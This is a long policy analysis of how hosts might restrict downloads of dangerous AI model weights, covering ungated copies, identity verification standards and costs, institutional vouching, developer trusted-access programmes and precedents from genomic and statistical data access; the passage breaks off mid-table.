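Users who are tired of waiting for approval can often download an ungated copy instead. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, another forum thread, someone complained of a long wait for several Llama models, and a reply recommended the ungated versions uploaded by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. Hugging Face applies the gate to a model's page, so copies uploaded to other pages aren't automatically gated. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* notes that neither fine-tuned versions nor direct copies of a gated model have to keep its controls.

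These copies are popular. Unsloth's *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct*, a copy of a small chat model that Meta gates, had 390,823 downloads in one month of 2026. Unsloth's *llama 3.2 1b*, the version without chat training, had 120,955 in a month. The number of people is certainly lower, because programs often download models automatically. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a tool for running models, which downloads a small Meta model during its routine tests.

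Nobody seems to have counted ungated copies across the whole hub. Two download figures from one company show that bypassing a gate can be routine, but not what share of gated models have ungated copies or how soon those copies appear.

These copies are not leaks, because the licence for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* allows anyone who accepts it to distribute the model, provided that they include the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta's gate therefore controls only downloads from Meta, and people who pass it may share the model with anyone else. A host that wants to restrict a model needs a licence that forbids sharing, as Carter and Butchello recommend for higher-risk biological tools, and a hub that will take down copies when it finds them.

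Licence terms don't reliably carry over when models are reused either. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced chains from dataset to model to application, and found that 37.5% lost at least one category of licence condition. Both audits cover licences in general, so their rates may not hold for gated models.

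*Don't Trust the Label* warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises them to add contracts or gated access. That advice is reasonable for the first person who downloads a model, but the next person may get the files from an ungated page, under a licence that omits the restrictions, and may never learn that they existed.

### What a click-through gate buys

A publisher who uses automatic approval gets a contact list, a contract and a small delay. The list helps somewhat with safety, because the publisher can use it to tell users about a newly discovered flaw or a corrected version. But it will be incomplete if ungated copies circulate. Meta, for example, has no contact details for people who downloaded only Unsloth's copies.

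The contract helps against people and companies who can be found and have something to lose. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a gate on Hugging Face meant to record each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users pass them on, so someone who receives them second-hand may never have agreed to the policy. Recording assent still takes little effort, and it makes it harder for a company that misuses the model to claim it didn't know the rules.

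Automatic approval takes only the minute or so needed to open an account, while manual approval can take days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) judged gates on downloadable systems unreliable as a technical mechanism, because approved users can share their credentials or the weights themselves, but held that gates still create a barrier to sharing. That seems right for casual users, but a determined user can make up a name and can probably open a second account after a rejection.

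For a small translation model, these benefits may justify making users fill in a form. If the example model were behind a click-through gate, a competent criminal would have the weights on the first day, and the host would have only a throwaway email address on record.

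## Verifying identity at the scale of a model hub

A host that wants more than a throwaway email address can ask for a university address, a passport or confirmation from an employer. A reply from a university address shows that the person can read that mailbox, and a genuine passport shows the holder's legal name. Neither shows whether the person has a good reason to want the weights, so the host has to review that separately.

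AI developers have little experience verifying identity at the scale of a model hub. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests about biology, notes that neighbouring fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. Most of the useful figures come from governments, which check millions of identities.

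### Email addresses, ORCID and university logins

The cheapest check is a code sent to an institutional email address. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional address. Carter and Butchello suggest the same for biological tools at their second-lowest risk level, and suggest that reviewers also look at the institution's website if they haven't heard of it. Software can do most of this for almost nothing. But a correct reply doesn't show whether the applicant is a professor, a first-year student or a former employee whose account nobody closed, and someone who stole the mailbox password can also pass. A fraudster can also create a domain and website for an invented institute.

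ORCID is a free register that gives each researcher a permanent number, so that databases can tell apart people with the same name. Anyone can open a record and write in their own career history. The numbers are public, so an applicant has to log in to ORCID to show that a record is theirs. Ten years of papers added by publishers would be tedious to fake, but a record opened last week is about as useful as a new email account. Carter and Butchello recommend checking that someone belongs to the scientific community from risk level 3 upwards, and they list ORCID and publications among the ways to do so. A reviewer can read a record in a few minutes, but a security researcher who works for a company may have nothing in theirs.

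University single sign-on gives better evidence of a current affiliation. The hub sends the applicant to the university's own login page, and after login the university's server sends the hub a signed message confirming that the person is a member, often with a role such as student or staff. If the university closes accounts promptly when people leave, the hub can catch ended affiliations by requiring a fresh login before each download. The main drawback is that the hub has to join the networks through which universities share logins, and many companies and smaller institutions don't belong to one. A stolen password still works, though less often where the university also requires a code from a phone. The hub also has to trust that the university checked the person's identity properly.

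### Document checks and the NIST levels

The usual reference for stronger checks is the Digital Identity Guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) published the current version, Revision 4, in July 2025. The guidelines grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. A student card with a photo can be fair evidence, and a driving licence is usually strong. Superior evidence carries a digital signature that a computer can verify, as the chip in a passport does. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), which express how confident a checker can be that people are who they claim to be.

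| Level | Evidence the applicant supplies | How the checker links it to the applicant | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | A code sent to an address on record, a face comparison, or a similar test | Online or in person |
| IAL2 | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair | A test for each piece when the check is remote, such as a face comparison, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a login to a linked account | Online or in person |
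| IAL3 | The same as IAL2 | A comparison with the photo or another biometric, and the checker keeps a biometric sample | In person or at a supervised kiosk |

At every level the checker must also collect a government identifier, such as a licence number, and confirm the applicant's details with a credible source. An email address, an ORCID record or a university login is not enough on its own to meet even IAL1.

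A contract that mentions these levels should name the revision, because people still use the 2017 definitions, in which IAL1 involved no identity evidence. The old definitions appear, for example, in *GSA Needs to Address Fraud Threats and Technical Issues*, 2026 testimony to Congress by Cruz Cain, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies.

IAL2 is the natural choice for an identity-verified tier, because IAL3 would require 10,000 people in different parts of the world to visit a supervised counter. In the most familiar IAL2 check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. Software inspects the document's security features, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and compares the selfie with the photo on the document.

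NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* limits the errors this software may make. Face comparison may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right one at most once in 100. Document inspection may accept up to one in ten fakes and reject up to one in ten genuine documents. A host could therefore buy a compliant service that lets a tenth of forged documents past the inspection stage.

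Besides forgery, criminals use stolen personal details or build synthetic identities by mixing real details with invented ones. They can also replace the camera feed with AI-generated video. NIST warns that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to this in some way, including a live video call with a trained agent, and that tests for a live person help but can't stop every attack.

In testimony, Cruz Cain describes suspected fraudulent accounts that had passed the IAL2 checks at Login.gov, the US government's shared login service. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated all of them, found signs of fraud, and expected the attempts to become much more sophisticated. The testimony doesn't include the number of accounts, so a host can't use it to estimate how often IAL2 fails.

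### What it costs to check 10,000 people

Automated services can easily handle the volume. Companies House, the UK's company register, began offering identity checks to company directors and owners in April 2025 and made them compulsory that November. Companies House (2025) reported that a million people had by then verified their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the British government's shared login. Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* (2026) puts the total at over 4 million by the end of April 2026, including more than 800,000 checked by accountants, solicitors and other authorised firms. Excluding those checked by firms, One Login verified roughly 13,000 people a day for the register over the winter, more than the example model's applicants for a month.

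Even a legal duty to verify their identity doesn't make everyone comply. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House, the UK company register, sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November and May. A model hub can't compel anyone to verify, and some users will choose another model instead.

Prices are harder to find. According to Biometric Update's *Login.gov to accept passports soon, mDLs by next March*, Login.gov charges government agencies $3 for a user in the year of the identity check and $1 in other years, with a minimum bill of $2,500. At that rate, checking the example model's applicants would cost $30,000. A private hub would have to buy from a commercial vendor. GAO's *GSA Should Demonstrate Its Implementation of Policies for Testing Data Backups* (2025) reports that vendors wouldn't give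 detailed prices even to GAO's auditors.

Small schemes may pay more per person. Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* mentions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes only about 200 checks a year, found Login.gov too expensive and chose the credit bureau Experian. A $2,500 minimum spread over 200 checks would come to $12.50 per check.

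Staff time costs far more than software. If an employee spends 20 minutes on each of the 10,000 requests, the job takes about 3,300 hours, or a month's full-time work for 21 people. At $50 an hour, that costs about $167,000, not including any review of what the applicants want the model for.

A cheaper arrangement is to check everyone with software first and have staff review only the failures. Companies House gives One Login's success rate as 75%. At that rate, 2,500 of the example model's applicants would need staff review, which would take about 830 hours and cost $42,000. With the $30,000 for software, the total is $72,000, less than half the cost of checking everyone by hand.

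### How many of the wrong people get through

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the checks stop 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. On average, one malicious applicant gets through and the host refuses about 500 honest people. If the malicious applicants act independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That chance matters more than the average number who get through, because one person is enough to leak the weights.

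| Change to the assumptions | Malicious applicants who get through, on average | Chance of at least one | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65% | 500 |
| Checks stop 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 500 |
| Checks stop 50% | 5 | 99.9% | 500 |
| 50 applicants are malicious | 5 | 99.5% | 500 |
| 10.5% of honest applicants fail | 1 | 65% | 1,050 |
| 25% of honest applicants fail | 1 | 65% | 2,500 |
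| Anyone who fails may try once more | 1.9 | 88% | 25 |

The checks would have to stop 99.5% of malicious applicants to keep the chance of at least one getting through below 5%. Nobody has published a measured rate for a scheme like this. The assumed 90% matches NIST's limit for fake documents, but it can apply only to people who pretend to be someone else. If five of the ten apply under their own names, even a perfect identity check will approve all five, and a check that stops 90% of the impostors will approve an average of 5.5 of the ten. Verification may still deter some of the five who use their own names, since the host would know who they were if it could trace a leak.

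The assumed 5% failure rate for honest applicants looks optimistic. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant test, in which 3,991 people across the United States tried five commercial systems on their own phones. The systems wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 53.1% of them, with three of the five close to 15%. A live service would probably reject fewer people in the end, because participants didn't learn whether they had passed and so couldn't retake a bad photo. But the study left out everyone who abandoned it midway, which makes the systems look better than they were.

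One Login has a 75% success rate, and Biometric Update's *Auditor demands better accounting from IRS for biometric identity proofing* reports a pass rate of about 70% for checks by the company ID.me for the US tax agency. Both rates imply a worse figure, but neither measures the share of honest people refused, because the failures include impostors and may include people who gave up. The 25% row is therefore a pessimistic case.

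Allowing a second attempt would cut wrongful refusals from 500 to 25 if failures were random, as with a blurred photo, but somebody whose passport the software can't read will fail every time. Attackers also get another try, and with new forged documents they can come back under a different name. To catch this, NIST allows a checker to search each new face against those of earlier applicants, with false alarms in at most one search in 1,000. For the example model, that could mean ten innocent people flagged, and NIST requires a manual review before the checker turns any of them away.

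Under the original assumptions, the host refuses about 509 people, of whom nine are malicious. A failed check is therefore very weak evidence that someone is malicious, and a host that shared its list of refusals with other hosts would mostly blacklist honest people.

### Unequal access and privacy

One of the five systems that Fatima and colleagues tested wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Two others, including the most accurate of the five, performed about equally well for every group, so a host can avoid much of this problem by choosing its vendor carefully. NIST now requires that biometric checks have error rates no more than 25% higher for any demographic group than for the whole population.

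Identity checks can be harder for people of some nationalities even when nobody is screening for nationality, because the system may not accept their documents. Companies House estimated in May 2025 that 117,639 people on its register lived overseas and came from 112 countries whose identity documents One Login couldn't accept. It set up a team of document examiners to verify them. These people made up about 2% of the register, but the share would probably be higher at a model hub, whose users are more international than the directors of British companies.

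NIST recommends that identity-checking services offer trusted referees, staff trained to assess applicants who lack the usual documents. It also encourages services to accept references from people who can vouch for an applicant. A host that budgets for software but not for staff leaves out the applicants who need this help.

Identity checks also accumulate sensitive personal data, such as passport scans. NIST tells identity verifiers to process no more personal information than they need, to get explicit consent before using biometrics, and to publish their rules for deleting biometric data. A hub may find it hard to confirm that a vendor complies. GAO asked Experian, ID.me, LexisNexis and Okta how they protect personal data, and all four declined to answer, citing business sensitivity. GAO eventually got privacy documents for two of them from another government agency.

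Some applicants also have reasons to avoid giving their names. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that scientists may fear being targeted for funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study. A host could reduce both problems by never receiving the documents. The checking service would tell the host only that an account had passed, and would keep the legal name for use if the weights leaked.

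### Vouching and *Know Your Scientist*

With vouching, the host relies on an organisation that already knows the applicant. The most developed proposal, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026), adapts the "know your customer" rules that make banks identify their account holders. Researchers apply through their own institution, which verifies their identity and job and confirms that the proposed use is legitimate and that they aren't on a government exclusion list. The host decides which institutions to trust and relies on their checks. Universities, government laboratories, non-profit institutes, hospitals and company research departments can all qualify, and the host should apply stricter standards to them for riskier models.

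In the next two layers, software screens what the biological tool produces for each user, and the host watches for behaviour over time that doesn't fit the declared project. Neither layer works on downloaded weights, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge, so only the vouching is left. They also say that identity checks without monitoring can't detect gradual misuse.

For the example model, vouching would mostly move the 3,300 hours of work from the host to the institutions. A university with 50 applicants would spend about 17 hours at 20 minutes each, perhaps less because the department already knows its own staff. Feldman and colleagues expect researchers to see a one-off request as a small addition to the approvals they already need. That seems reasonable for large universities, but the paper reports no trial.

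Independent researchers and outside collaborators without an institution would need one to sponsor them, and the sponsor would have to vet and oversee them. Feldman and colleagues think few unaffiliated people need the most dangerous biological tools, since a design has little practical effect until someone tests it in a laboratory. This argument doesn't apply to the example model, because a person needs only a computer to find and exploit software flaws, and independent researchers do legitimate security work.

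The proposal also treats an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but refusal is poor evidence of risk, since a university may refuse because nobody there has met the applicant or because sponsorship brings it work and no benefit. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy already favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some of Feldman and colleagues' suggested criteria for trusting an institution, such as federally funded research, would add to that bias.

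An institution can also be fake or have a dishonest employee. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced state could set up a front organisation and that no access system fully solves the problem of insiders. They see the scheme mainly as a deterrent to people acting alone.

If an institution vouches for the wrong person, its penalty is loss of access and reputation. A host can cut off an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users or ignores their misconduct, and hosts would share lists of those they exclude. Feldman and colleagues don't say who would be legally liable for any resulting harm.

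Losing access to a hosted tool would hurt a laboratory that uses it every day, but an institution that had already downloaded the weights would lose only future versions. A host of restricted weights would therefore need a contract, signed by both the institution and the researcher, specifying who pays after a leak. But heavy liability would discourage institutions from vouching for researchers. If one voucher in 1,000 went wrong and cost the university $1 million, the expected cost per voucher would be $1,000. A university might accept that for its own professors, but probably not for an independent researcher it barely knows.

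Feldman and colleagues point to the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, as a precedent for delegating access decisions. Laboratories in that programme register with the government, appoint a responsible official and decide which of their staff may have access, but the Justice Department also carries out a security risk assessment of each person. A model hub that relied only on institutions to vouch for their staff would lack this second check.

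## Vetting researchers who ask for restricted weights

After an identity check, someone still has to judge the applicant's institution and purpose. Few developers have vetted applicants before letting them download weights. Meta took applications for OPT-175B and the first LLaMA, and the main current example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model.

Most of the recent experience with vetting comes from trusted-access programmes, in which a developer loosens the safeguards on a hosted model for approved users. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for cybersecurity and the life sciences. They ask applicants for more than Google DeepMind does, although a wrong approval should do less harm because the model stays on their servers. A host that uses their procedure to vet requests for weights should treat it as a minimum.

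The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning a broader platform, which Carter and Olsen describe in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. It would bring together biological data and AI tools for users around the world, with stricter checks on people who want the parts that are easier to misuse. Technical development has just begun.

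| Scheme | What approval brings | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | The weights | People at non-commercial organisations | 2–3 business days |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Hosted access with looser cyber safeguards | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Two days for the lowest tier, two weeks for the middle one, none for the highest |
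| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Hosted access with looser cyber safeguards | Individuals and organisations | None stated |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Hosted access to life-science models | Organisations with a business agreement, and laboratories at US universities | None stated |
| CEPI's platform | Use of shared data and tools | Researchers, health officials, vaccine makers and others | Not yet running |

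### The steps in order

None of these schemes has every step that a careful host of restricted weights would want. Put together, they suggest the following procedure.

| Step | Options, from light to strict | Who decides | What an applicant should be able to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | A short form, a project description, or documents that depend on the type of applicant | The host's staff, who check that it is complete | A lost or misread document |
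| Affiliation | A web page, an official register, or confirmation from the institution | The host's staff | A factual mistake |
| Purpose | A list of permitted uses, a paragraph, or a case that nothing less would do | Specialists in the field | The judgement, before a different reviewer |
| Institutional signature | The applicant, the head of the laboratory, or an officer who can bind the institution | The institution | A refusal to sign, within the institution |
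| Use agreement | Standard terms or a negotiated contract | The host and the institution | Terms the institution can't legally accept |
| Decision | Approval, a lower tier, or refusal | The host, perhaps with an outside panel | Whether the host followed its own criteria |
| Renewal and revocation | A duty to report changes, a fixed end date, or withdrawal after a breach | The host | The alleged breach |

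### Application and affiliation

Applicants for the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* start with a short form, where they enter a work email address, a Google account, their name and country, and the name, country and website of a non-commercial organisation. Boston University tells its researchers to expect one more question, about whether they will share the weights with colleagues, and then the terms of use. By that account, Google doesn't ask what the applicant wants to study.

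The vetting for AlphaFold 3 is therefore more a check on affiliation than a review of research. It suits a developer whose main aim is to keep commercial users out. Someone vetting people for a model capable of cyberattacks would need to ask much more. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only on its own server and released the weights later in 2024, which The Decoder (2024) presented as a response to criticism of the server-only access.

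Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, requires different evidence depending on the applicant and the tier. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms, and organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. The middle tier, Red Team Access, covers authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. An established testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a software vulnerability.

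A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. This second route takes longer to check, but it is a good idea because it lets a firm qualify on the work it has done.

The two developers also require different proof. If an organisation has no website, Google will accept a LinkedIn page as evidence that it exists. Anthropic warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough and asks for links that its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. Anthropic's standard is better for dangerous weights because a fraudster can make a LinkedIn page in an afternoon.

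The host should also record the limits of an affiliation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that one university laboratory's approval doesn't extend to other departments. AlphaFold 3 has looser terms, which allow sharing within an organisation. The University of York's *AlphaFold 3* guide says that people who complete a form agreeing to the terms should automatically join the group with access on the university's computing cluster within 24 hours.

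If each of the example model's 300 holders were an institution that let 20 people use its copy, 6,000 people would have access. Unlike Hugging Face's gates, Google's process puts a unique identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file, tied to the form submission. But when a whole cluster shares one copy, the identifier shows only who requested it. An organization hosting restricted weights would do better to approve a named team. Anthropic does this for its two higher tiers, with limits of 75 and 25 users.

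### Review of purpose

According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company wants applicants to its general biology programme to have a research purpose that fits their institution. That test would catch a marketing agency asking about virus genetics but not a virologist with bad intentions, whose research purpose would fit.

Anthropic sets a harder test for its highest tier, Specialized Access, which covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. Applicants must show they have permission to test such systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. The same test works well for weights, because it makes applicants explain why hosted access wouldn't be enough. Someone studying how fine-tuning removes the example model's refusals has a plausible answer. An account on a server would probably be enough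 for someone who wants to scan their own company's code for flaws, and the host could offer that instead.

Judging those answers takes people who know the field. If specialists spent an hour on each of the example model's 10,000 requests, the reviews would take about 62 people a month. If quicker checks on documents and affiliation came first and left 1,500 applicants, the reviews would take 1,500 hours, or nine or ten specialists working for a month. The specialists would then approve one in five of those applicants to reach 300 holders.

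Appeals would add little to this workload. If a tenth of the 1,200 people refused at this stage appealed, a different specialist could read all 120 files in about three weeks. Workload is therefore a poor excuse for not allowing appeals at the purpose review, where reviewers are most likely to make a debatable decision.

### Signature and use agreement

A scientist can agree to terms personally but usually can't bind their university to them. For GPT-Rosalind's institutional customers, OpenAI lets any verified member with authority to represent the organisation apply, but a verified owner or administrator of its account has to accept the terms before access begins. An account administrator may still lack the authority to sign a contract with serious penalties, so a host of weights should ask for an officer who has it.

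The agreement for AlphaFold 3 forbids commercial use, sharing the weights outside the organisation, and using the model's output to train a similar model. Google may keep records of each request and download for a long time to investigate violations.

OpenAI's contracts go further in dealing with breaches and misuse. In its cyber programme, false information on the form is a material breach. Customers must also cover third-party claims that result from misuse of their access, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. In the biology programme, customers must report any suspected unauthorised access or misuse within 24 hours.

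Those terms need changes before a host could use them for weights, because reporting a stolen file promptly doesn't get it back. The agreement should focus more on prevention by naming the people and machines that may access the weights and requiring deletion when the project ends. Unlimited liability is harder to recommend, because it would discourage vouching and make institutions less willing to sign for outsiders.

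### Decisions, renewal and revocation

Reviews can take anywhere from a few hours to more than two weeks. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes running into Claude's cyber safeguards one morning and getting approval from Anthropic's programme that afternoon. Boston University reports waits of a few hours to a few days for AlphaFold 3. Anthropic says high demand is pushing Red Team reviews past its two-week target, and it sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government.

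Anthropic makes the wait easier by giving applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request. An organization that hosts weights could similarly give applicants hosted access during the review. Most applicants could then start work, which would also reduce the pressure on reviewers to hurry.

Developers publish much less about outcomes. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme from a limited pilot to a planned scale of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this doesn't show how many people OpenAI turned away. The application guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI contain no refusal rates.

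Applicants also have few rights of appeal. Google grants access to AlphaFold 3 at its sole discretion and offers no appeal on the form. OpenAI tells GPT-Rosalind applicants who question a decision to follow the instructions in the notice or contact its support staff. Anthropic lets refused applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a certificate but not someone who thinks the reviewer was wrong. Anthropic does mention appeals for failed identity checks, which are mostly a matter of fact, and can check the stored records when reviewing an appeal.

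Approval should also expire, because people change jobs. Under OpenAI's separate programme of free credits for researchers, credits don't transfer to a new institution, so the researcher has to apply again. The host of the weights could set an end date, when the holder either confirms that the project is still running or deletes the file. For the example model, six months would be reasonable, since everyone expects an equally capable open-weight model by then. The host can't verify deletion, but it can require a signed statement before sharing future versions.

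Of all the rules for hosted models, those on revocation make the least sense to copy for downloadable weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to cut off a user at their own discretion, which is reasonable when suspending an account stops the harm. Once a user has the weights, the host gains nothing by cutting them off quickly, so it can hear their side first. A finding of misuse can still count against them the next time they apply. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for a model that interprets DNA sequences, makes applicants warrant that Google hasn't already cut them off for breaking its terms.

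### Whether a credential predicts good conduct

Developers often screen researchers by job title and publications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires applicants for free access to ChatGPT to hold a faculty or postdoctoral post and to have published relevant research in the past three years. Anthropic wants the head of a laboratory to apply for its scientists' plan. These criteria are a sensible way to give a valuable product to people who will use it, but they are weak evidence about who would misuse a dangerous model.

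The effect of vetting is easy to overestimate because limiting the number of holders has a large effect by itself. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 applicants are malicious, as assumed earlier, and that 2,000 of the 10,000 have relevant publications.

| How the host picks 300 holders | Malicious holders, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery from all 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| By lottery from the 2,000 with publications, one of whom is malicious | 0.15 | 15% |
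| By lottery from the 2,000 with publications, four of whom are malicious | 0.6 | 48% |

Even a lottery cuts the number of malicious holders from 10 to an average of 0.3. Requiring publications halves that if one malicious applicant in ten has them, compared with one honest applicant in five. If the attackers are better qualified than the crowd, the requirement makes things worse. That could happen with the example model, where a state hacking team may have more impressive CVs than most honest applicants. (Nobody should hand out weights by lottery, but a credential rule ought at least to beat one.)

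There seem to be no published measurements of how often credentialed users misuse restricted models. The best argument for credentials is that people with a career have something to lose and can show they know how to handle the material. The argument is stronger for biology, where an employer also controls the laboratory, than for hacking.

OpenAI doesn't appear to consider credentials enough for its life-science models. *Request access*, its form for GPT-Rosalind's research preview, lists what OpenAI looks for: channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who misuse their access, and a named person responsible for oversight. These requirements concern how the institution would detect and handle a bad employee, which is more useful to know than how many papers the employee has written. They depend largely on the institution's own statements, so a host should ask for documents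 and check some of them.

### Whether developers favour friendly researchers

A developer that vets researchers itself decides who can examine its product. It might favor researchers who buy from it, work with it or speak politely about it, and a critic it refused would have no way to prove why.

Some selection rules leave room for this. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open only to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. Qualified customers at the April 2026 launch of OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The criteria in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is vague enough for a reviewer to justify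 almost any choice.

None of this shows that OpenAI has turned anyone away for being critical. The company says that buying its services doesn't guarantee access to its specialised cyber model. It has also opened other routes, including free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects under its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, and it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain to evaluate the model and its safeguards. But without figures on who applied and who was refused, outsiders can't test for favouritism.

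In 2026, safety researchers outside the developers argued that they were falling behind employees, who could use stronger models earlier and with fewer safeguards. They wanted access both to study the models and to speed up their own work. Some reported that cyber filters blocked research on AI control, which aims to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do. Developers had programmes for loosening cyber safeguards, but the critics knew of no equivalent for safeguards on AI research. Selection by usefulness to defenders didn't help them either. Anthropic's early partners for Claude Mythos were mainly organisations whose software a very large number of people depend on, so a small safety laboratory with excellent security could still have failed to qualify.

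Developers have reasons for caution unrelated to silencing critics. Each additional group with powerful access adds an account that someone could steal or abuse. Services that let outsiders fine-tune a model may reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes distillation, in which people use thousands of fake accounts to extract a model's abilities and may then release them without adequate safeguards. Developers also don't always make decisions alone. Anthropic, for example, built its life-sciences programme in partnership with the US government.

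These reasons justify checking safety researchers thoroughly, but not excluding them. A few dozen outside evaluators would add little risk if hundreds of employees already had similar access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects roughly this view. Its signatories commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including where appropriate to the model version with the fewest safeguards, while protecting the model's security.

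The host could remove most of the suspicion of bias by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each refusal, and reporting each year how many applicants of each type it approved. Reviewers should not handle applications from people who have criticised or worked for the developer. An outside panel could hear appeals, much as data access committees already decide who may use sensitive genomic data. The developer would still need a veto for security reasons, but it should have to record each use.

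Access terms can discourage critics even after they have been approved. Safety researchers sometimes have to make a model misbehave to study it, but OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned them for their work that they must still follow its usage policies. A use agreement for weights should say which tests the holder may run and let them publish the results without the developer's permission, apart from a short delay for fixing dangerous flaws.

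### Independent researchers and poorer countries

An independent researcher must name a non-commercial organisation on the form to get the AlphaFold 3 weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept individuals into their cyber programmes, but Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access. Even someone with a long record of finding software flaws can't get Red Team Access as an individual. Its conditions include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

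Those conditions protect against a real risk of leaks. Anyone who steals a laptop with the example model on it has the weights, and one person working from home is less likely to notice an intrusion than a bank's security team. But the case for banning individuals is weaker for hosted access. A host could accept a solid body of public work in place of an employer and start the person with a hosted account. It could then consider providing a copy of the weights only if the project needed one and an institution agreed to store it.

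Nationality and location can be barriers even for researchers who work at institutions. OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.1, it offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to add more in the US and abroad. A researcher in Kenya or Bangladesh could meet every scientific criterion and still have no way to apply.

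Wealthy institutions can also more easily supply the evidence reviewers want. This matters for CEPI because an outbreak could begin somewhere with few wealthy institutions. Carter and Olsen want clear, objective criteria set in advance for every level of access. At a CEPI workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants also wanted decisions about who counts as trusted to depend on local context, with representative and transparent governance.

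Those two aims conflict. A fixed rule, such as a minimum number of publications, holds everyone to the same standard but shuts out researchers in places with less research funding. Judging each case in context lets reviewers allow for such differences, but also makes it easier for them to justify bad decisions. One workable compromise is to fix what an applicant must prove while accepting several kinds of proof. For instance, the host could require evidence that somebody supervises the work, and accept a letter from a national health ministry as readily as a certificate from a university's compliance office. The host would then need to pay for regional staff or partners who can read the letter and know whom to call about it.

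## What controlled access to genomic and statistical data shows

Medical and statistical agencies have vetted researchers for decades, while AI developers have only recently started. The agencies face much the same problem as the host of a restricted model, because outsiders have good reasons for wanting sensitive files but copies are hard to get back. The agencies' records are useful mainly for showing what happened after researchers were approved, since AI developers' programmes reveal little about this.

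### How five systems work

PhysioNet, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs, distributes hospital records and other medical data in tiers much like those of a model hub. Some files are open to everyone, some require a signed agreement, and the most sensitive also require an approved account and a training course. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. Anyone can see its summary results, but a committee must approve access to individual records. UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers.

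The other two systems hold government statistics. The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers let researchers use confidential records from the Census Bureau and other agencies, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar secure service.

| System | Who approves access | What the user has to do | Where the user works on the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet | PhysioNet's staff, for the most sensitive files | Identify themselves, take a course and sign an agreement | Mostly on their own computer |
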